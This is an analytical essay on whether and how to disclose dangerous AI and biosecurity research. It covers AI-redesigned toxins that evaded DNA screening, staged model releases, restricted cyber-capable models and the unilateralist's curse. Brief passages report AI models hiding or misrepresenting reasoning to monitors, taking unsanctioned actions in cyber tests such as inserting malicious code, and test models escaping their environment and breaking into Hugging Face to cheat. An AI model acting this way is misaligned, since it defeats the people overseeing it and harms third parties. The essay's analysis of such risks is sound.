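Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing arguments for disclosure from computer security. They doubt that the arguments carry over, mainly because AI often exploits the way people deal with one another. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which programmers cannot patch.

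Readers who take warnings about convincing fake text seriously may start to distrust true reports as well, so warning the public may not be enough, though some researchers thought it would be. A warning helps when people can respond by installing an update, but it helps much less when they have no good way to tell which reports are true.

Automatic detection might solve the problem, but Shevlane and Dafoe give two reasons for caution. First, attackers can use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector had caught, the detector recognised the remaining ones less reliably, unless the team first trained it on many of them. Second, even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch a caller imitating the executive, somebody would have to monitor telephone calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people.

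People defending against the misuse of AI may also learn less from published research than attackers do. Some defenders are large technology companies with many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

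This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a few examples rather than a count of cases. Some social weaknesses are also easy to fix. For example, a company can require employees to call the executive back on a known number before sending money. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many misuses will have some remedy, and claim only that the remedies will be harder on average.

Their argument also creates a difficulty for coordinated disclosure that they do not discuss. A private warning works when a few people can make the repair for everyone else. If the weak point is that people trust familiar voices, the defenders include everyone with a telephone, and nobody can warn them all privately. The author must then either tell the public or tell nobody.

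Who can repair a weakness matters more than whether the research involves AI. A recent case in biology shows this, because the danger came from AI but a few companies could repair the weakness.

### The Paraphrase Project

Scientists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that codes for it from a company, which uses software to screen orders for toxins and other dangerous proteins. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin thousands of times on a computer, as an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They then asked companies to screen the results. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, virtually all of the redesigned sequences passed. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up their report and told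 them, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

Microsoft and its partners treated the discovery like an unknown flaw in a widely used program. They told a small group of people who could help and kept it from everyone else until they had a fix. They chose whom to include by asking how easily each person could have repeated the work. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes Jacob Beal, who worked on one of the screening programs, as saying that if someone is already in the room there is "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

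Beal's rule resembles the point about what attackers would know anyway, but it may cover too many people, because someone might have the skills to repeat the experiment without ever having thought of it. Shevlane and Dafoe make this distinction when they say that many people could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few could have had the original idea.

Wittmann said on Microsoft's podcast in October 2025 that all the major screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. But this repair was for ricin, and the team needed to know whether it would work for other proteins. The team added 61 more toxins and 10 viral proteins, for a total of 72. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the number of redesigned versions at roughly 76,000. The original programs varied widely, and some flagged hardly any of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

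Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint from December 2024, that the repaired programs caught an average of 97 per cent of those versions. Because this is an average across programs, a customer might have found one company's screening weaker than another's. The team made none of the proteins and used computers to judge which were likely to work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, told WBHM that testing them in a laboratory would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

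The team kept its work confidential for ten months, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Horvitz recalls that around July 2024 the team told DNA companies worldwide about the weakness and where to get the improved software. It did so through an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries. This is what the framework would predict, since a few organisations could install a fix that protected everyone else.

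The delay was also less risky than it would have been in computer security, where attackers constantly search for flaws. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to misuse such orders may be close to zero. If so, nobody was likely to exploit the weakness during those ten months. But by the same reasoning, publishing immediately would probably have helped very few people do harm, so the case for secrecy depends on how much damage one of them could do.

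### A paper that nobody could reproduce

Wittmann said the team took a few months to patch the software and write and extend the first paper, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave the team conflicting advice. Some wanted full disclosure so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others feared disclosure would help people with bad intentions.

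The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because he wanted to prevent some people from reproducing it. A sceptical scientist and a poisoner would need many of the same details, so the team could not satisfy the journal through better wording alone.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) chose tiered access for their most sensitive material. They published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* that October and gave that material to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). The lowest of the three tiers contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening programs caught, and the highest contains the code.

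Anyone who wants the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The rules also provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

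Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast that the team had asked what each piece of information would add to what was already public. This allowed it to publish much more in *Science* than in the preprint. She also said that people who had read several papers about the dangers of AI in biology found this one more convincing because it contained data. Defenders can easily ignore a warning without evidence, so withholding the data may leave the flaw unrepaired.

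### What tiered access costs

Controlled access makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. An approved scientist can repeat the analysis, but if she finds a mistake, her promise of confidentiality may prevent her from showing others the evidence. Readers without access have to trust her, the authors or the committee.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four repaired programs a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without any changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on their earlier results. The researchers also cite a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that current design tools may not be able to make proteins that still work and get past the repaired programs, but they expect better design tools to defeat this kind of screening eventually.

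The 2026 paper usefully extends the original study but is not an independent check, since all 12 of the *Science* paper's authors are among its 13 authors. They withheld its supplementary data too, and direct readers to IBBIS.

Slow publication also has a drawback. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it tested were already two years old when the paper came out. If each study took two years to publish, four more rounds of testing would be due before outside researchers could read the first.

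Researchers may also find it hard to get access. Alexanian says that most people with a good reason should be able to get the material, and that IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them respond. Applicants need a recognisable institution or a good explanation of why they don't have one. A biologist at a small college in a poor country may find this requirement harder to meet than a professor at Johns Hopkins would.

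In *Science* in February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed a similar approach to dangerous biological data, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). They compared it to the controls governments already place on access to medical records to protect privacy. They want to restrict only a narrow range of new pathogen data, and they say governments should ensure that the rules do not shut out scientists from poorer institutions and countries. One of them, Jassi Pannu, said there was still no expert-backed framework for deciding which data are dangerous enough to restrict.

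The flaw-finding team would also exclude people if it gave its program only to approved maintainers. Suppose small volunteer projects, whose users suffer a tenth of the break-ins, cannot get approval. They start repairs when the rival publishes at the end of month 2, and finish at the end of month 8. Their users suffer 6 units of harm and everyone else suffers 36, so the total is 42 instead of 40.

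Those 2 extra units of harm might be worth accepting. If the team approved everyone, a thief might get the program at once and spread it, and the harm would be 60. Strict approval would do less harm overall if the risk of this that it removed were greater than one in ten. But all of the extra harm falls on the users of the volunteer projects, who suffer 50% more harm than if the team had trusted the people who maintain their software.

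Whether the IBBIS scheme excludes many legitimate researchers depends on how it works in practice. Alexanian said in October 2025 that she hoped a number of people would get access, and that those who failed would tell IBBIS why. The 2026 paper lists where to apply, but not how many people had applied for the earlier material or received it. A low number of approvals could mean that few scientists need the data or that the process puts them off, so IBBIS would also have to publish its refusals, its reasons for them and how long applicants waited.

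## How AI researchers and companies have argued about disclosing dangerous capabilities

AI developers face much the same decision as the flaw-finding team. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that a new model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company described what the model could do but refused to put it on general sale. Some praised this as responsible disclosure, while others complained that Anthropic had disclosed too little.

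### Four things a developer can disclose

A developer can reveal that a dangerous capability exists, publish the test evidence for it, explain the method that produced it, or release the model itself.

| What the developer discloses | What defenders gain | What attackers or rivals gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Time to prepare | Knowledge that it is possible |
| The test evidence | A way to judge how serious the warning is | Hints about which attacks work |
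| The method | A way to check and repeat the work | Instructions for building a similar model |
| The model | A tool for finding and repairing flaws | The same tool |

The same danger can be a reason to tell people that a model exists and a reason not to release it. If a model can break into most hospitals, for example, hospitals urgently need to know that it exists, but strangers should not have it.

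Evidence of a dangerous capability can be risky to publish or reproduce. A sceptic may not believe in the capability until she sees a successful attack on a program that people use, but publishing the attack would put those people at risk. Repeating a method is the surest way to check it and is usually harmless in science, but a laboratory that repeats the training of a dangerous model creates a second one.

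A developer can release a model by selling access to it or by publishing its weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports.

### From the malicious-use report to GPT-4

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned that AI would make some attacks cheaper and others possible for the first time. It asked researchers to reconsider the field's habit of publishing nearly everything. It suggested that they assess the risks of some work before publication, share some results only with trusted groups, and learn from coordinated disclosure in computer security. Two of the 26 contributors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark,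 then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

OpenAI tried a policy of this kind a year later. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text in fairly convincing English, and said that people might use it to produce fake news or spam. At first it released a small version, with 124 million parameters, and a paper about the design. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

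The paper explained much of how to build the model. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Because OpenAI had explained the method, it could keep such a model from the public for only about six months.

Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had announced in June that he would also release a copy of GPT-2, but changed his mind. He didn't think the model was very dangerous, but he thought somebody would one day build one that was, and that the field needed habits of caution before then.

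Researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risks to get attention, according to the student news site RubicOnline (2026). Others complained that the policy kept the model from academics who wanted to study it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no wave of fake news followed the full release. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger, though it could hardly have been sure of that in February. It had also called the policy an experiment, and the nine-month delay did fairly little harm.

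By March 2023 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 without explaining how it had made the model. It had done the reverse with GPT-2, explaining the method but withholding the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave the model's scores on many examinations and described dangerous answers that early versions had produced, but left out the model's size, training data and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past.

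OpenAI had both competitive and safety reasons to hide the method from rivals, so outsiders could not tell how much each had mattered. A company worried about safety should still want independent scientists to check its work, while one worried only about competition has little to gain from showing them its method. OpenAI did say it planned to give more details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

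### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to let defenders be the first to use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

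Anthropic disclosed a lot of evidence about Mythos Preview without releasing the model. It published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described testing the model on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Anthropic's previous best model had turned such flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

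Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train its Mythos model specifically to hack. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, so there was no special method to hide, and any company that made similar improvements would probably get a similar model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected this to happen within six to 18 months. He told Axios that the company therefore needed to discuss the capability publicly, so that the security industry would know what might be coming (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

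Carlini and colleagues think that such models will eventually help defenders more than attackers. They compare them with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expect the danger to come before defenders have caught up, and restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start.

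Maintainers had a lot to do in that time, since more than 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it made its announcement.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a dangerous model but withheld some of the model's capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the company's rules, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

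On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra was the first of its models to reach the threshold. It planned to release the model soon, but to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a programme called Daybreak Blue would later give more defenders access to those functions. OpenAI released the model a few days later. Its *Safety overview* says that the company had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions, which were meant to work whether a user asked for the action or the model took it unprompted.

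This policy gives the public much more access than Anthropic did in April. A chemist or a novelist can use Astra, but OpenAI blocks attempts to use it to break into a bank. The policy therefore depends on that block working. A thief who gets around it can use the model's dangerous capabilities, whereas in April he would first have had to get into one of the about fifty organisations with access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI can fix a weak block on its own servers, though perhaps only after someone has exploited it.

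### Results from a public tester

Companies choose which of their own results to publish, but the public also has results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models. In May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it published results for five models and reported that several had answered more than 600 questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. It explained how it had measured this capability but identified the models only by colour, so readers did not learn which companies had made them.

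More recently, the institute's findings have been about named models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, a finding neither company could easily use as advertising. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

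The institute had good reasons for keeping its 2024 questions private, although this meant outsiders had to trust its scores. A developer could train a model on published questions, and the model's score would then show only that it remembered the answers. In biology, a list of the important questions might also help someone plan an attack.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos announcement "a PR play", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). In an interview he posted as *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* (2026), he said that many smaller models were just as capable. A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell makes its other models sound impressive. It also gives up less by withholding the model if it had no plans to sell it, and Graham told Axios that Anthropic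 had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

The best evidence for Schneier's view comes from the security company Aisle. According to RubicOnline, Aisle tried eight small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had described, four days after the announcement, and all eight detected them. But Aisle started from flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, and detecting a flaw takes much less skill when you know where to look. To match Mythos Preview, the small models would have had to find the flaws in entire programs and then write exploits for them.

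If Schneier is right about the small models, withholding Mythos Preview achieves little, because thieves can already download some of those models. His criticism doesn't weaken the warning, though, because maintainers would then need to hurry even more than Anthropic thought.

A company can also answer the charge that it only wants publicity by pointing to the expense and delay its caution has caused. OpenAI delayed Astra and says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outsiders cannot easily check how great these were, but a company that only wanted publicity could have got it more easily. The developer Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview because he was not one of the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought the delay was reasonable because it gave defenders more time.

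### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Schneier was more measured in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay he wrote with the computer scientist David Lie. They accept that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly, but they object that it showed the public "a highlight reel" of successes and left out how often the model reports flaws that don't exist.

The false-positive rate matters a great deal because sound code is much more common than flawed code. Suppose a model examines 10,000 pieces of code, of which 50 contain a serious flaw. It finds 49 of the 50 and wrongly reports a flaw in 2 per cent of the other 9,950. That makes 199 false reports, so about four out of five reports are wrong, even though the model misses only one flaw. A thief or a maintainer would still need an expert to separate the real flaws from the false reports.

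Carlini and colleagues have a partial answer. They mostly looked for mistakes in how programs handle memory, which an automatic tool can confirm by checking the program as it runs. All 112 flaws that Anthropic's earlier model reported in Firefox this way turned out to be real. But there is no such tool for many other mistakes, such as a booking system that shows one patient another patient's appointments. Anthropic also says that its contractors gave the same severity rating as the model to 89 per cent of 198 flaws. That figure does not supply the missing number either, because Anthropic had sorted the reports before the contractors saw them.

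Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason does not apply to the rate of false alarms, which would not help an attacker find any particular flaw. Schneier and Lie want to require companies to publish overall figures like this, and want independent auditors to check them.

Carlini and colleagues concede that readers will find some of their claims hard to verify, and offer a way to check them later. They ran each secret document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and published the string. Nobody can practically recover the document from the string, or write a different document that gives the same string. When Anthropic publishes the document, no later than 135 days after warning the software's maker, anyone can run it through the same function and see whether the strings match.

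A match proves that Anthropic had that document in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the flaws Anthropic chose to record this way were typical. Readers have to judge the flaw's seriousness from the document. Google's proof about its secret quantum circuits was more ambitious, because readers could check it immediately without seeing the circuits.

People can sometimes act sensibly on a warning without seeing the evidence. In December 2026 three American government offices issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the situation was still unclear but advised his readers to upgrade anyway. Acting without the evidence is reasonable when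 people would have to make the change eventually. A hospital told to switch off its drug pumps, however, could fairly demand to see the evidence first.

### Who profits and which defenders get access

Companies can also make money from caution. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and it is selling a capability that it withholds from other people. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview once its partners had used up their free allowance. In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how they had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

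Closed companies also stand to gain if governments restrict rivals that publish weights. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that this could amount to regulatory capture, in which large firms use safety rules to keep out competitors. He may be right about the effect, and the companies' motives are a reason to check their claims more carefully. But those motives don't show that the claims are false, and Amodei is right that nobody can recall published weights.

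The choice of customers affects security too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that success in cybersecurity used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now depends partly on who gets access from the AI companies. Schneier and Lie think it was sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but they expect Mythos Preview to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as the programs in medical devices, factories and regional banks. An attacker who knew one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there. Most engineers who could use the same knowledge for defence had no access to the model, and patients who depended on the medical devices had no say in who got it first.

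Schneier and Lie therefore want access for academics and specialists in neglected fields. One reader of Schneier's website objected that professors would share the model with their graduate students, making abuse more likely. He is probably right that giving more people access increases the risk, but that risk has to be weighed against the risk of leaving hospital software unexamined.

Anthropic has since widened access somewhat. In October 2026 it announced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, depending on their work. An engineer who repairs drug pumps no longer has to work for one of the original partners to get access, though she still needs Anthropic's approval. The company suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run such work.

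### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders could at least argue about Mythos Preview, because they knew it existed. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* criticized companies for becoming less open, even about models they were already selling. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded an AI policy institute, wanted companies to disclose dangerous capabilities soon after noticing them, so that people would have more time to prepare.

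His proposal changes what triggers the duty to disclose. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that leading models spend months inside a company before release, so if the company reports only when it releases a product, the public hears late. If it never releases the model, the public may not hear at all. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using the model heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release it.

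The dispute sharpened that November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

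OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even when this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's reply is correct, and it exposes a gap in the usual argument for withholding a model, which assumes that the danger comes from users. A model that may act against its developer's wishes is a risk as soon as someone runs it, and unreleased models have already done harm without any outside user. Models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to cheat on the test.

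Keeping such a model internal can also leave the public worse informed, because only the staff and their guests can examine it. Once a model is on sale, thousands of outsiders try it and report what they find. So a company that stops releasing its strongest models has more reason than before to say what they can do, although thieves and hostile governments would also learn whose weights are worth stealing.

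Business Today describes a compromise under discussion that would give customers limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would share some of the benefits but would not reduce the danger inside the company.

Stopping the training of new models would reduce that danger. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the argument from replaceability again, and agreement between the companies would weaken it.

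Readers cannot check what the anonymous employees told Mills, just as Schneier could not check Anthropic's rate of false alarms. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Texas congressman Greg Casar said the American people deserved to hear from the employees directly.

### Pachocki's case for publishing a measure of progress

The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures that companies usually keep secret. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers need a shared measure of their models' power before they can agree to limits.

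He proposed a measure from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. Testers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 per cent and GPT-4 40 per cent. A recent model reached about 0.76, or 47 per cent, and began to solve mathematical problems that OpenAI's researchers had wondered about for years.

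Nobody had predicted this would happen at 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities he cannot foresee to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on this measurement and others, and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. One condition might be a new way of monitoring models, to replace reading their written reasoning.

Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thinks the need for common safety measures is more urgent. He disclosed evidence of the models' capabilities without releasing the strongest model or explaining how to train it. A company that used safety only as an excuse for commercial secrecy would have had little reason to publish these figures.

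Microsoft soon followed, reporting a figure of 0.819 for one of its own models, using OpenAI's test data with permission. Mowshowitz, who discusses the reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, urged Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He added that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and that American securities law might make releasing such a number risky for the company before mid-December.

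The measure has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists. Companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their figures usually can't be compared. More seriously, the measure misses improvements that come after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build a much more dangerous model, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

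Publishing the figures could also encourage a race. A rival now knows that remarkable mathematics appeared at about 0.76, and if it can measure its own models on the same scale, it can tell roughly how far it has to go. The companies need comparable figures to agree on a limit, so they cannot reach an agreement without some of this risk.

### Safety research that may also speed up AI

Pachocki published his figures to make AI safer, knowing they might help other companies build stronger AI. Safety researchers have long argued about the same problem in their own work. One early dispute concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, which became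 a huge commercial success and drew more companies into the field.

Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would soon have found a similar way to make their models useful, so the research had sped this up only slightly. He also thought that holding it back would have left people underestimating what models could do and made later progress more sudden.

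A few months later Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the question about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he said he supported the research but did not think all of it should stay public indefinitely. Someone who understands how a model works may see how to make it much stronger, and he wanted researchers who reached that point to stop publishing.

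Interpretability research had already helped improve language models on a small scale. In late 2022, the designers of H3, a new kind of language model, used a test from Anthropic's interpretability research to find what similar existing designs lacked, and then improved on them.

Researchers still have good reasons to publish. Others can correct their mistakes, and students can join the field. Publishing a technique that catches misbehaving models also lets every developer use it, whereas a company that keeps it secret protects people only from its own models.

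Developers have continued to publish at least some of this research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) reports that researchers use them to look for differences between the reasoning a model gives and what happens inside it. The research also has commercial motives. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage from it, since some customers need to know why a model made a decision.

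The case for openness became stronger in 2026. If the most advanced models hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources said, every developer needs another way to find out what its models are doing. Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's models for hidden faults, wrote in September that this testing was becoming very hard and would need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability.

The case for secrecy also became stronger. Pachocki thinks AI systems could make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, partly because researchers in his field have often missed simple ideas for years. If he is right, an AI system might soon follow up a remark in an interpretability paper that no human reader would have pursued, and help a company train a much stronger model. He also doubts that research on controlling AI will keep pace.

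It sometimes helps to publish evidence of a dangerous capability without the full method. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) describes how to test whether a model can turn software flaws into attacks. A good test of this skill could also be good training for it, because developers often improve models by rewarding them for passing tests. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the scores and general design but sharing the tasks only with other testers.

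Other developers cannot use an interpretability tool without learning how it works. A researcher could share the tool privately with safety teams at other companies, but their colleagues who train the models might learn about it too. Withholding makes most sense for a result that would make training much cheaper or more effective but would do little to help anyone catch a misbehaving model. Tools for detecting hidden reasoning seem to help more with catching misbehavior than with training, so researchers should usually publish them.

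## Who should decide what is published

A result stays secret only while everyone who has it keeps quiet. Suppose ten teams have the flaw-finding method, and nine decide that publishing it would do more harm than good. If the tenth disagrees and publishes, thieves still get the method. The most optimistic team has in effect decided for everyone, and it is also the team most likely to have underestimated the danger.

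### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If publication would do more harm than good, and each of the ten teams has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent. The chance that at least one team publishes the method is therefore about 65 per cent.

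In the general version, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it as V plus a random error. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. If V is negative, the probability that a given person wrongly thinks it positive is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, one person deciding alone acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time, but at least one person in a group of five does so 58 per cent of the time. If V is −3, somebody in a group of five acts wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is modest compared with people's uncertainty about it, and that uncertainty may be very large for a new kind of danger.

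The model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public, so competition for credit would make matters worse. But real teams' errors may not be independent. If all ten teams rely on the same mistaken report about how fast hospitals install repairs, they will tend to be wrong together, and the true figure will lie between 10 and 65 per cent.

Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more damage than the information would. It is perhaps too soon to say whether they were wrong. Thomas Austin was more clearly wrong. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but Austin did so in 1859 because he thought a few would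 do little harm.

### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a person in this position should lower her chance of acting alone by enough to cancel the bias. The teams could start by sharing their evidence and reasons. But they may not know about one another, and a team that describes its method to find out who else has it may spread the information it is worried about. The teams may also still disagree after talking.

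A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth because the winner has usually overestimated it. The team's decision to publish matters only if every other team has decided against publishing, so it should ask how dangerous it would consider the method if it knew the others had all refused. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, a team with one rival should publish only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and a team with three rivals only if it estimates more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the common idea that the curse affects all agents, and this calculation shows why that idea is too simple. But few researchers could quantify their uncertainty or say how many rivals they have.

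The remaining option is for researchers to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which Bostrom and his colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party will remove the bias, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person decide. If the ten teams let one of them choose for all, the chance of a wrong release falls from 65 per cent to 10 per cent. If they vote, and publish only when at least six are in favour, it falls to about one in 7,000, provided their errors are independent. When they cannot hold a vote, each team can try to predict the result.

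A vote among the people able to publish leaves out the patients whose records might be stolen. It also leaves out any team that thought automated search too dangerous to develop, so the voters will tend to be people who were optimistic from the start. Bostrom and his colleagues raise both problems without resolving them. They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, but observe that national laws can recreate the curse between countries, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to allow it.

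### When one party can block publication

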